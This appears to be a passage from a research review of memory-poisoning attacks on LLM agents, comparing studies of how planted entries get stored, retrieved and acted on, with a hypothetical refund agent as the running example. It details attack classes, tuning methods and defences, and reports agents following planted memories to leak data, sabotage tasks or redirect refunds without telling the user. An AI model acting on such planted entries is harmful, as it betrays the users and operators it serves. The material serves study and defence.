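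The second defense measured perplexity, or how hard the text is for a language model to predict. Tuned passages often read as gibberish, and the filter removed them on E5. Attackers who used shorter or more fluent text kept most of their success.

Tian and colleagues tried filtering InjecMEM's record at retrieval instead. Three prompt-injection detectors lowered the average retrieval rate only from 46.5% to between 35% and 39%. A perplexity filter strict enough to stop the record every time also blocked 71.8% of harmless entries. The record consists mostly of ordinary words about the domain, so its average perplexity is probably close to that of genuine conversation. PipePoison also kept working against eight defences, with success rates between 41% and 66%.

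A more direct way to check for hubs would be to test each new entry against varied sample queries and hold back any that the retriever returns for too many unrelated queries. This should catch an entry designed to match everything. It would be less useful against an entry designed for one topic, because a genuine rule about damaged goods should also be retrieved for most complaints about damaged goods. It could also hold back legitimate general rules, such as an instruction to confirm the order number first.

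### Disrupting an agent and steering it

Getting an entry retrieved for many unrelated queries is most useful when the attacker's goal doesn't depend on the query, as with disruption. An entry that makes the refund agent refuse to answer works whether the customer writes about a vase or a password. InjecMEM's main experiments tested disruption, using a fixed insult and a refusal to answer any questions as the chosen output. They show that a planted record can take over a reply, but not that it can make an agent carry out a particular action correctly.

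POISONCRAFT's aim also suits almost any query, because a system can add a link to an otherwise correct answer. The attacker still steers the system towards a chosen result, but that result doesn't depend on what the user asks.

Most harmful actions work only in certain situations. An entry that redirects refunds to the attacker's account can take effect only when the agent is about to pay a refund. If the agent retrieves it for a question about a forgotten password, the attacker gains nothing and someone may notice the entry. So the attacker only needs the entry to match queries about refunds, and they already know that topic from choosing the action.

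In a test by Ben-Tov and Sharif, ten planted passages promoted an invented phone brand to people searching for a new phone. The brand appeared in the top ten for 76% of unseen queries, compared with 0% when the same advertisement was not tuned. The attack barely affected real brands, and the iPhone's share fell only from 77.5% to 75.0%. A defender who watched only for a general decline in search quality would probably have missed it.

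Retrieving a planted passage still didn't guarantee that it would influence the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif also planted ten passages hostile to Harry Potter in the text of the novels, then questioned a chat application that searches uploaded documents and returns three extracts. They had prepared the passages from web searches about him, not from the questions they later asked. The application retrieved at least one planted passage for 65% of the 20 questions, but only 35% of the answers turned negative about him.

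## Knowing what the memory will store and what it already holds

An attacker who correctly predicts a customer's question can still fail, because the agent may drop or reword the planted text when it writes to memory, and the entries already there compete with the new one in every search. Outsiders can rarely see those entries, but they can often learn about the storage rules from public documentation.

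### What rewriting does to an entry

In the TF-IDF example, the injected entry that contained all four words of "customer duplicate invoice refund" scored 0.95, ahead of the genuine memory at 0.76. Suppose the refund agent's memory system summarizes the entry before storing it, keeping "refund" and "policy" and replacing the rest with "overcharge", which has a weight of 4. A reader might think the summary means the same thing, but it shares only "refund" with the query, so its score falls to 0.35.

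Embedding search would reduce the loss, since "overcharge" is close in meaning to "duplicate invoice". It would help much less with a trigger phrase, which works through its exact tokens and may mean nothing in context. Rewriting could also help an attacker. If the system rewrites entries and queries in the same standard vocabulary, they can match even when the attacker and the customer chose different words. No experiment discussed so far measures how often that happens.

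An entry can also be stored but missing from the text that the retriever searches. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its searches return facts extracted from that text. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the planted text word for word, but the facts returned for the later request did not include it. An attacker therefore can't predict what a search will return just from knowing that the system stores everything.

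### MINJA in a memory that keeps everything

The attacker in MINJA is an ordinary user of a shared memory who knows one term that the victim's question will contain. Dong and colleagues tested each term on 30 later questions (10 for the question-answering agent) that the attacker had not used, so the attacker didn't need to know the victim's exact question. *MemPoison* overstates the requirement when it describes MINJA as needing poisoned text specific to each target question.

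However, the attacker had a good idea of what such questions usually look like. For each term, Dong and colleagues picked 10 or 15 attack questions containing it, apparently from the same public collections as the test questions. A clerk who uses a hospital's agent every day would have this knowledge, unlike someone who had only found a patient's ID number.

| Agent | Model | Storage | Attack success |
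|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III data | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, eICU data | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Storage averaged 98.2% and attack success averaged 76.8%. Storage was above 95% in every setting, but attack success was above 70% in only three of the six.

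The health-records and question-answering agents stored every completed request, and the shopping agent stored those it carried out correctly, so the storage figures don't test a selective storage policy. Dong and colleagues counted an injection as successful when the agent produced the intended reasoning in reply to the attacker's own request. The 98.2% therefore measures how often the attacker got the agent to produce a bad record, which was then stored unaltered.

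*MemPoison* tested MINJA on one memory that keeps text verbatim and on three that extract and rewrite it. Each memory held 2,000 harmless entries. The table gives the storage rate followed by the attack success rate.

| Memory | Personal agent | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 100%, 45% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 29% |
| A-Mem | 72%, 26% | 44%, 11% | 63%, 17% |
| LangMem | 27%, 3% | 78%, 3% | 98%, 1% |
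| Mem0 | 17%, 3% | 17%, 3% | 53%, 14% |

MINJA's records contain a chain of reasoning, and the paper explains that the memory system may discard parts of the chain or split it into separate entries. In the financial agent with LangMem, the record survived in 98% of attempts, but it ranked first for only 1% of the test questions, compared with 36% when the memory kept it verbatim.

The trigger attack AgentPoison suffered even more. It succeeded 43% to 72% of the time with verbatim storage, at most 31% of the time on A-Mem, and at most 2% on the other two. *MemPoison* gives three reasons:

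- The extraction step may drop the trigger because it seems irrelevant to the rest of the text.
- It may store the trigger and the harmful content as separate entries, so a search finds only the trigger.
- It may reword the trigger, which then no longer matches the one in the query.

A false statement with no trigger got into all three selective memories at least 87% of the time, but it never ranked first for a test question. These systems did little to keep falsehoods out, and mostly stopped the attacks by separating the harmful content from the words that would have retrieved it.

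The comparison probably underrates MINJA. *MemPoison* presents its own attack as an improvement on the others. By default, the paper planted one entry in one exchange, while Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 attack questions per term. MINJA did poorly even with verbatim storage, and on the medical agent it did slightly better with A-Mem than without rewriting.

### What a description of the memory is worth

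An attacker who knows how a system writes its memory entries can prepare text that is more likely to end up in them. Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring this advantage with the tuned version of their attack, which uses test runs and a description of the memory system.

| Memory system | Storage, untuned and tuned | Retrieval, untuned and tuned | Success in later sessions, untuned and tuned |
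|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 60.75%, 77.42% | 56.70%, 71.65% | 7.90%, 21.02% |
| Letta | 98.92%, 95.70% | 64.88%, 72.21% | 15.30%, 46.26% |
| A-MEM | 98.92%, 97.85% | 89.84%, 93.37% | 21.02%, 44.01% |
| Memora | 97.85%, 98.92% | 86.18%, 92.81% | 20.38%, 29.76% |
| Graphiti | 98.39%, 100% | 33.43%, 30.61% | 7.76%, 9.31% |

Tuning raised the storage rate substantially only on Mem0, the one system that had often failed to store the text. Mem0's retrieval rate also rose, but only because the text got past the extraction step more often. Tuning did not make stored text easier to find, since the retrieval rate divided by the storage rate was about 93% both before and after.

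On Graphiti, an attacker who tuned the text using a description of the system got it stored 100% of the time, but it appeared in the returned facts slightly less often than without tuning. On Letta and A-MEM, most of the gain came from the agent acting on the entry more often after retrieving it.

The experiment doesn't show how much the description and the test runs each contributed, since every version of the attack had both or neither. On three of the five systems, tuning also made the planted text less likely to take effect in the session where it arrived. On Graphiti, that rate dropped from 23.12% to 4.30%. A defender who looks only for immediate misbehavior could conclude that the tuned text was less dangerous.

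### Attacks grouped by the storage rule they exploit

In MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, the attacker relies on public documentation. The benchmark contains 3,240 test cases in six classes, each aimed at a particular way agents decide what to save. Both agents tested, OpenClaw and HERMES, ran GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings.

In the table, the first figure for each agent is the storage rate. The second is the share of stored entries that changed the agent's behavior in a follow-up session.

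| Attack class | Storage rule it exploits | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The agent obeys requests to save something, even when they come from a document | 18.25%, 44.23% | 42.67%, 86.33% |
| Conditional command | The same, delayed until the user gives an ordinary "yes" | 67.89%, 13.79% | 76.00%, 92.76% |
| Repetition | When the agent condenses its history, repeated claims seem important | 45.10%, 11.31% | 85.17%, 69.86% |
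| False fact | The agent saves whatever seems relevant | 8.33%, 5.93% | 64.50%, 42.12% |
| False precedent | The agent saves accounts of tasks that went well | 31.67%, 11.72% | 73.33%, 35.45% |
| Poisoned skill | The agent turns finished tasks into procedures without checking the steps | Not applicable | 58.33%, 61.67% |

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to exploit when they write to memory and retrieve from it more readily. HERMES saves more often under its standing policy, and it condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, which planted text can easily reach. Multiplying the two rates for each class gives an average overall success of about 5% on OpenClaw and 44% on HERMES across the five classes that apply to both. The largest gap in storage was for false facts, whose storage depends entirely on how loosely the agent interprets "relevant".

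These results fit the conclusion, but they come from only two agents, which differ in many ways. The benchmark didn't change one storage rule while holding the rest of an agent fixed, so it can't show how much a stricter rule would help OpenClaw or HERMES.

The tests were also more favorable to the attacker than the threat model suggests. For each test case, a language model wrote both the planted text and the later request, which was meant to prompt recall of the entry. A real attacker can't be sure the next request will fit. Dash and colleagues don't describe filling the stores with genuine entries, so the planted ones may have had little competition.

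Text that fits a storage policy is hard to filter out because it resembles the material the policy is meant to collect. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.44% of attacks in the first three classes but only 42.50% in the other three, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples.

Another option is to apply a stricter rule when the agent writes to memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, had a health-records agent score each candidate entry for trustworthiness and store only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which left the memory free of malicious entries but useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 were malicious.

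### Competition for k places

A single injected entry reaches the model only if fewer than k genuine entries score higher. Suppose the store holds n genuine memories on the topic and each has a probability p of outscoring the injected entry, independently of the others. Then

P(retrieved) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i memories from n. With p set at 0.3, the formula gives these probabilities:

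| Genuine memories on the topic | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 4% | 24% | 95% |

Doubling the number of competing memories cuts the attacker's chances at k = 3 by a factor of ten, and raising k reverses most of that drop. Real scores aren't independent, because an entry that matches a query poorly tends to score below many memories at once. Changes in n and k would therefore usually have smaller effects than in the table.

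An attacker who could read the refund agent's memory would know which subjects already had many entries. An outsider can still make a reasonable guess, because the shop has probably handled hundreds of double charges but no complaints about a kettle that went on sale yesterday.

In Dong and colleagues' main experiments, few stored records competed directly with MINJA's. The shopping and question-answering agents started with empty memories, and the health-records agent started with four entries. The researchers then mixed the attacker's requests with 30 or 50 harmless ones, none of which contained the victim term. In the health-records tests, the attacker's 15 requests therefore made up at least a fifth of the store, and no other user had asked about the targeted patient or drug.

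They also varied the number of harmless requests for three terms per collection, with the number of attack requests fixed:

| Harmless requests | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Health records, eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Attack success fell by more than half on MIMIC-III but hardly changed for the shopping agent. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and have much the same form for every patient. A genuine question about another patient can then look as similar to the victim's question as the planted record does. Fewer stored records probably resemble a request for a particular product as closely. The total number of entries matters less than how many resemble the later request.

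Planted entries can also interfere with each other. When an earlier attack on a different term had poisoned the memory, MINJA's success rate fell from 50.0% to 30.0% in one MIMIC-III test and from 86.7% to 70.0% in one eICU test.

### Six correct memories

In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues re-tested MINJA on a health-records agent whose store already held correct memories. They used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, each meant to make the agent answer a question about the first patient with the second patient's data. With an empty store and k = 3, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B.

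They then started the store with six correct memories, two of which concerned the patient under attack. Success fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Doubling the attacker's preparatory requests from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving more entries did:

| Entries retrieved (k) | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

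The agent ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Any added text increases this distance. An entry that repeats the later question exactly and adds 60 characters has a distance of 60, while a genuine question about the same patient might differ by only 20. The planted requests carried extra text pointing to the other patient, so the genuine memories ranked above them. When the agent retrieved three memories (k = 3), most or all of them could be genuine. A higher k also brought in lower-ranked entries.

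With six correct memories and four from the attacker, the store held about ten entries when the victim's question arrived. At k = 10, the agent retrieved nearly all of them, so ranking no longer kept the attacker's entries out. The attack still succeeded less often than with an empty store, probably because the agent also retrieved correct examples alongside the planted ones.

The paper's "injection success rate" on GPT-4o-mini also rose with k, from 26% to 50%, then 100%. Sunil and colleagues attribute the rise to more planted memories reaching the context. If so, the figure is closer to a retrieval rate than a storage rate. For Llama, where the rate stayed above 93%, they interpret the same measure as acceptance into memory.

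Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to become very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records. That may be true for a patient staff often ask about. But if nobody has asked about a patient before, the attacker's record competes only with similar questions about other people, and Dong and colleagues' results show that this competition can be strong or almost absent. The re-test also gave the attacker at most four preparatory requests, compared with 15 attack questions in the original health-records experiments.

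The percentages are weak evidence about current systems because both models date from 2024, the test covered a single pair of patients, and 6% of 50 attempts is only three successes. The direction of the effect is better supported. Yang and colleagues, using a 2026 model, also found that planted text came back less often after a long history of genuine conversations.

### Memory that the agent always loads

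Raising k until it equals the number of entries turns a searched memory into a loaded one. Every stored entry then reaches the model whatever the user asks, so P(retrieved, given stored) is 1 and the formula for overall success becomes

P(success) = P(stored) × P(used, given stored)

The vocabulary of future queries no longer matters for delivery, although most entries can still do harm only when a suitable task comes up.

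Knowing the storage rules becomes more important instead, because entries compete for space rather than rank. HERMES's threshold of 2,200 characters is only about 350 English words. Each time the system condenses its memory, it may drop or reword an injected entry that it had already stored. Adding words to match future queries would only use up space.

HERMES doesn't load all of its memory automatically. According to Dash and colleagues, it can load a stored skill when a task matches the skill's scope, so an attacker who poisons a skill still has to anticipate the kind of task. Loading an entry also doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. Among entries that HERMES had stored, conditional commands changed its later behavior much more often than false precedents did. If HERMES loaded both kinds automatically, as Dash and colleagues' account implies, the difference came from how the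 model used them.

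## Knowing the agent's task, and why a retrieved entry may go unused

An injected entry can reach the model and still have no effect. Suppose an attacker plants an entry in the refund agent's memory stating that large refunds go out through a different account. A customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the entry ranks first because the message is about refunds. The agent reads the entry, looks up the order and gives a date. The attacker predicted the topic correctly but gained nothing, because the agent had no payment to make.

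Someone who had worked alongside the agent would know when in a case it pays refunds, which tools it has and which rules it normally follows. This knowledge could help an attacker get an entry retrieved, because it supplies the task's vocabulary, or get it used, because the model is more likely to follow an entry that fits what it is doing. To distinguish these effects, researchers can compare tasks that suit an entry with tasks that don't, and measure retrieval and use separately.

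### Ignored entries and refused ones

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 200 planted memories on each of six models in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. Each memory was meant to make the agent take a harmful action, such as leaking data or sabotaging an operation. They gave the agent the memory in every run, so retrieval could not fail.

The agent performed or attempted the attacker's action in 546 of the 1,200 runs (45.5%). It openly refused in only 86, 49 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all the other runs, it did the user's task and ignored the memory. The user therefore gets no warning, and the entry stays in the store until a later request fits it better.

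Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the successes to what they call contextual assimilation. A planted memory works best when it can pass for useful background, such as a user's preference or a step in a workflow. The model can then follow it while appearing to do what the user asked. In the refund shop, a false rule about payment accounts looks relevant when the agent is paying a refund but not when it is resetting a password.

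### Related and unrelated requests

To test this, Pulipaka and colleagues split the later requests evenly between "goal-adjacent" ones, which were on a topic related to the planted memory, and "goal-distant" ones, which were not. For the memory about payment accounts, a request to refund a broken vase would be goal-adjacent, and a request to rewrite a product description would be goal-distant.

They report overall success rates, from storage to use, under three ways of supplying memories. For agent actions with a separate memory manager, the highest rates among five models were 66.0% for related requests and 5.0% for unrelated ones. With embedding search, the highest rates were 69.9% and 27.5%. The two figures in each pair come from different models.

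The table compares related and unrelated requests within each model, with the figure for related requests first in each pair. It leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored only three planted memories in each half.

| Model | Retrieval, memory manager | Overall success, memory manager | Overall success, embedding search (estimated) | Use, all memories in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.1%, 13.9% | 63.0%, 3.0% | 69.9%, 21.6% | 84.0%, 13.9% |
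| GPT-5.5 | 98.7%, 20.0% | 65.0%, 2.0% | 65.8%, 10.0% | 78.5%, 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9%, 18.2% | 60.0%, 5.0% | 61.9%, 27.5% | 86.2%, 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.6%, 18.5% | 66.0%, 3.0% | 67.6%, 16.2% | 78.3%, 12.3% |

The last column is the clearest test because every memory was in context, so search played no part. The agents still acted on the planted memory six to eight times as often when the request was related to it. The two halves used different attack goals, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

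Embedding search also returned the planted memory every time, for both related and unrelated requests. The difference in overall success there should therefore also come from use. However, Pulipaka and colleagues didn't measure use under embedding search. They took the use rate from the runs with a memory manager, on the grounds that the two were nearly the same.

The 27.5% estimate is probably too high. Gemini had stored 66 planted memories in the unrelated half. The manager passed 12 of them to Gemini, presumably those that seemed most relevant, and Gemini acted on five. The estimate applies this 5-in-12 rate to all 66. With every memory in context, Gemini acted on 10.6% of the planted ones, for an overall success rate of 7.0%. Embedding search also returned the memories that the manager had rejected, so the true figure is probably closer to 7% than to 27.5%.

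With the memory manager, most failures on unrelated requests happened earlier, at retrieval. For three of the four models, moving from related to unrelated requests cut retrieval by a larger factor than it cut use. The manager is itself a language model, and it judged relevance in place of the agent. An entry that fits the request poorly therefore counts as a retrieval failure with the manager and as a use failure without it.

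Retrieval was easy in these tests because each store held only 40 to 60 memories and the embedding search returned 5 or 15 of them. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that planted instructions about operations are also close in meaning to agent requests in general.

By contrast, when the search returned five memories, it found planted memories about a user's tastes and beliefs for 90% to 92% of related requests but only 3% to 6% of unrelated ones. An attacker who plants that kind of memory needs to know the topic of the requests just to get it retrieved.

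### A-MEM on tasks in one domain

MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures retrieval and use over longer periods. It runs 155 task sequences on five memory systems, covering four domains (office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging). Of the sequences, 93 stay within one domain, 31 mix all four, and 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversation. The attacker has one aim in each domain, such as making the agent send a particular email, recommend a particular hotel or transfer a small sum.

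On single-domain sequences, A-MEM returned untuned planted text on 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those, for an overall success rate of about 21%. On about 69% of later tasks, the agent received the planted text but did not act on it.

A-MEM's retrieval rate was already so high that perfect retrieval would raise overall success only to 23%, whereas success would have been 90% if the agent had acted on everything it retrieved. Once the text was in the store, the attacker may have been unable to prevent some of the agent's failures to act on retrieved text, because fragments also count as retrieved and may not contain enough for the agent to act on.

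### When the next task is in another domain

In the mixed sequences, the agent can retrieve text planted to affect banking tasks while it is arranging travel. The table compares later tasks in the attacker's target domain with later tasks in the other three domains. The use rate is calculated only over tasks for which the agent retrieved the planted text.

| Memory system | Retrieval: target domain, other domains | Use: target domain, other domains |
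|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 81.97%, 66.00% | 27.26%, 5.37% |
| Letta | 57.78%, 54.96% | 65.87%, 11.59% |
| Mem0 | 45.15%, 35.64% | 38.91%, 7.64% |
| Memora | 83.98%, 71.24% | 28.62%, 4.54% |
| Graphiti | 30.05%, 7.55% | 36.41%, 0% |

The first four systems retrieved planted text only slightly less often outside the target domain than within it, but once it was retrieved, the agent used it only a fifth to a sixth as often. Overall success on A-MEM fell from 22.34% to 3.54%, and nearly all of the drop came after retrieval. Graphiti, by contrast, returned planted text only a quarter as often outside the target domain, and the agent never acted on it there.

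The comparison may understate how much use depends on the domain. Outside the target domain, the use rate covers only tasks for which the search returned the planted text, and these are probably the tasks the text resembled most. If the text had been retrieved for randomly chosen tasks outside the domain, the agent might have acted on it even less often.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the planted text is less relevant to the task when the domains differ. Missing tools could also explain part of the drop, because an agent comparing hotels may have no way to transfer money. An attacker would need different knowledge to address each problem. The agent's tools could be learned from its documentation, but judging what will seem relevant partway through a task takes familiarity with the work.

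### Fifty harmless conversations first

The opposite happened when Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation into memory before the same mixed sequences. The averages below cover tasks in all four domains, and only about a quarter of those tasks were in the target domain, so the use rates start lower than in the previous table.

| Memory system | Retrieval: without history, with history | Use: without history, with history |
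|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99%, 37.98% | 11.78%, 12.27% |
| Memora | 74.42%, 44.18% | 11.34%, 12.03% |
| Mem0 | 38.02%, 19.38% | 16.92%, 13.32% |
| Graphiti | 13.17%, 5.32% | 20.76%, 28.99% |
| Letta | 55.66%, 7.94% | 25.67%, 0% |

The search returned the planted text less often on every system, and about half as often on A-MEM and Mem0, because the harmless entries competed with it for places in the results. Once the text was retrieved, agents on A-MEM and Memora used it about as often as before. Overall success fell from 8.24% to 4.66% on A-MEM and from 8.44% to 5.32% on Memora, almost entirely because of the drop in retrieval.

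A change of domain therefore mainly reduced use, while a longer history mainly reduced retrieval. This makes it less likely that the use rate was just another measure of how well the text matched the request. If it were, a longer history should have reduced use along with retrieval, and the change of domain should have reduced retrieval much more.

Letta doesn't fit this pattern, because both rates fell sharply. Planted text still came back in about 200 later sessions, but Letta may have dropped the instruction when it summarized the text.

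### Telling the attacker about the memory and the domain

When Yang and colleagues tuned the planted text with test runs and descriptions of the memory system and the domain, the agents acted on it more often after retrieving it. These are the use rates on single-domain sequences:

| Memory system | Use, untuned | Use, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Letta | 23.59% | 64.06% |
| A-MEM | 23.39% | 47.13% |
| Memora | 23.65% | 32.07% |
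| Graphiti | 23.21% | 30.41% |
| Mem0 | 13.93% | 29.33% |

The test runs alone could have produced this gain, without any help from the description of the domain. The attacker learned from them whether text had failed at storage, retrieval or use, and the final selection favored the version that most often changed later behavior. An attacker could find more persuasive wording this way without understanding banking or travel any better.

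One successful attack can also make later ones more likely. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the memory system may record what it did, and later searches can return that record along with the original entry. With tuning, the share of retrievals that included at least one of these later records rose from 40% to 63% on A-MEM and from 23% to 54% on Letta. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction make it look like an established requirement. In the refund shop, one payment to the wrong account could become the precedent for the next. An entry that fits one task well can therefore improve both retrieval and use of the instruction on later tasks.

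The same tuned text also had very different effects on different models. These are the results for Letta:

| Model | Retrieval | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.21% | 64.06% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.49% | 36.93% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 100% | 15.09% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81.81% | 6.03% |

The attacker had tuned the text on Luna, which retrieved it least often and acted on it most. Luna wasn't always the most vulnerable, since GPT-5.4 mini used the text more often when the memory system was Memora. Yang and colleagues changed the model that writes the memories and the model that runs the agent at the same time, so the retrieved text may also have differed. Even so, nearly perfect retrieval led to little harm on some models, and an attacker who understands the task but not the model could badly misjudge how often the agent would use the text.

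### A poisoned example at the top of the results

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines whether a monitor that sees only an agent's tool calls can detect memory poisoning. One of its experiments also distinguishes between retrieving a poisoned entry and using it. The experiment recreated a MINJA-style attack on GPT-4.1. The surrounding system searched a bank of past cases and placed matches in the model's context as examples to follow. The poisoned case showed an email being sent to an unauthorized address.

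The experiment ran 30 trials on each of twelve versions of the poisoned case. The versions differed in the domain of the cover task (the ordinary work the case appeared to be about) and in how they presented the instruction. The system delivered the poisoned case in all 360 trials, at a median rank of 1, but GPT-4.1 carried out the attack in 141 of them. Three versions never succeeded.

Better retrieval could not have helped those three versions, because the poisoned case already reached the model every time. Leong says the attack's viability depends on the domain. This supports the view that the task matters after retrieval, but the evidence comes from only one model and twelve texts. Leong treats the experiment as directional evidence, because too few distinct versions produced successful attacks to meet the study's own standard.

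Another of Leong's experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker planted a false compliance rule about where to send email, which the agent had to look up with a memory tool. The user asked the agent to check its memory for policies first, which made it more likely to retrieve the rule. The agent retrieved it in all 108 trials in which the rule was only in the memory store, but the attack succeeded in only 36.

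### Requests that every assistant gets

When the agent's task is common, an attacker may need only generic knowledge to get an entry both retrieved and used. GhostWriter, an attack published in July 2026, targets everyday requests such as sending email. These requests are easy to predict, and an entry about sending email is likely to look relevant when a user asks the agent to send one.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, agents acted on planted memories in 90.0% of server administration runs, 61.1% of email marketing runs, 42.6% of customer support runs, 36.7% of online storefront runs and 9.3% of social media runs. The results don't show why the rates varied, but Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that the attack works best where the ordinary work already involves system actions, communication or handling files. Each type of work covers only five to ten attack goals, run on six models, so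 one or two unusual goals could change a figure substantially.

The refund agent's task is harder to guess than a general email assistant's but easier than a specialist's. An outsider can guess that it looks up orders and pays refunds, but probably not that the shop wants a photo first and tells customers to keep broken glass. If the outsider planted a procedure that demanded a return, it would contradict the genuine memories retrieved with it. A former employee could write one that departs from normal practice only at the step the attack needs to change. This should make the model more likely to accept it, though the studies above didn't test attackers with different amounts of inside knowledge.

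### Fit with the task and knowledge of it

Two comparisons provide the main evidence that domain knowledge matters more for use than for retrieval. Pulipaka and colleagues put every memory in context and found that the model used them far less on unrelated requests. Yang and colleagues found that changing the domain had little effect on retrieval in four memory systems but a large effect on use. Both comparisons hold the model and scoring method constant, which makes the direction of the effect fairly convincing.

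The size of the effect is harder to compare across studies, because they differ in three ways that can change the use rate:

- The planted material takes different forms. Pulipaka and colleagues plant false memories about the user, Yang and colleagues plant instructions in a tool's output, and Leong's first experiment plants a worked example.
- The studies run different models, and the Letta results show that changing the models alone can move the use rate from 6% to 64%.
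- They count success differently. Pulipaka and colleagues have a language model judge the record of each run and include attempted actions. Yang and colleagues check the agent's actions and answers against the attacker's aim, and Leong checks who receives the email.

The claim also depends on retrieval being easy. MemoryDojo's mixed sequences contain at most 60 task sessions, and its memory systems return at least five entries per search, so planted text often comes back even when it has little to do with the task. Ben-Tov and Sharif searched collections of millions of passages, and there retrieval of planted text fell sharply when the attacker knew only the topic instead of the exact query. An attacker facing a store that large would first need domain knowledge to get the planted text retrieved.

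These experiments also varied the later task, not what the attacker knew about it. They show that an entry works better when it fits the task, which gives an attacker a reason to learn about the task, but they don't measure how much that knowledge helps. An attacker who knows very little can still get a good fit by choosing a common task, and even detailed knowledge can fail to help if the model ignores the entry. A direct test would give one group of attackers the refund shop's public website and another group its staff manual, then measure how often the same agent stores, retrieves and uses each group's entries when given the same customer messages.

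## How much knowledge a threat model should grant the attacker

Anyone testing the refund agent first has to decide what the imagined attacker knows. Almost any memory will look weak if the attacker knows the next customer's exact words, and safe if the attacker knows nothing about refunds. A sensible default is an attacker who knows the agent's domain, meaning the subjects it deals with, the words people commonly use for them and the kinds of action it takes. This attacker doesn't know the next message or what the memory store holds.

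### The case for an attacker who knows the domain

Four premises support this default:

- An agent's purpose is usually public. The shop tells customers that its assistant handles refunds.
- Typical questions follow from the purpose. People ask a refund agent about broken, late and wrongly billed orders.
- Knowing the topic is often enough to get an entry retrieved.
- Agents act more often on entries that fit the task.

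If all four hold, someone who has only read the shop's website can do much of what someone with access to its inbox could. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* likewise gives its attacker no knowledge of future queries beyond their domain.

The second premise is weakest for personal assistants. A stranger can guess that people ask an assistant about their subscriptions, but not that a particular user will ask how many playlists they have. An attacker needs private knowledge to falsify that number, but not to promote a product. The threat model should therefore base the knowledge it grants the attacker on the harm it covers.

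General-purpose assistants raise a different problem, because knowing their purpose, which is public, does little to help an attacker predict the next request. Attackers can instead target requests that nearly everyone makes, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* does, or choose a subject and wait for the user to raise it. For example, a company that wants an assistant to recommend its accounting software only has to match questions about accounting software.

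Crowded stores cast doubt on the third premise. *MemPoison* tested the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT with 50, 200 and 500 background records. Larger stores weakened the attack but also made the agents less accurate when there was no attack, probably because planted and genuine entries both had more competition. With 500 records, the corruption rate was still between 38.6% and 44.4%, or about 21% when Mem0 searched by embeddings alone. But only about a tenth of the background records came from the same domain as the attack, and the researchers had removed any that closely resembled the target case. Competing records on the same subject can weaken an attack far more. Sunil and colleagues found that six correct memories nearly stopped theirs.

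Word-matching retrievers weaken the third premise too. In the TF-IDF example, guessing three of the query's four words wasn't enough to outrank a genuine memory.

These last two objections concern how much domain knowledge helps an attacker, not whether the attacker has it. Knowledge that an attacker can get from a website in an afternoon belongs in the threat model, even if it turns out to be of little use against a particular store. A test can then show that the store resists an informed attacker. If the threat model leaves this knowledge out, a good result could just mean that the attacker was badly prepared.

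### Whether secret vocabulary is a defense

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should need to be secret, because users can easily replace it. Security engineers have since applied this principle well beyond ciphers.

For an agent's memory, the system includes the retriever, the storage rules and the number of entries the agent retrieves. The shop should assume that attackers will learn all of these. Kerckhoffs's principle applies less to future queries, which are neither part of the system's design nor a key, so it doesn't require a tester to give the attacker the next customer's message.

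The shop could still hope that attackers won't know how its customers write. But their vocabulary makes a poor key:

- The shop doesn't choose it and can't replace it after a leak.
- The same customers use the same words in public reviews and in messages to other shops.
- A nearly correct key opens nothing, while a nearly correct guess at the vocabulary still earns a partial score.

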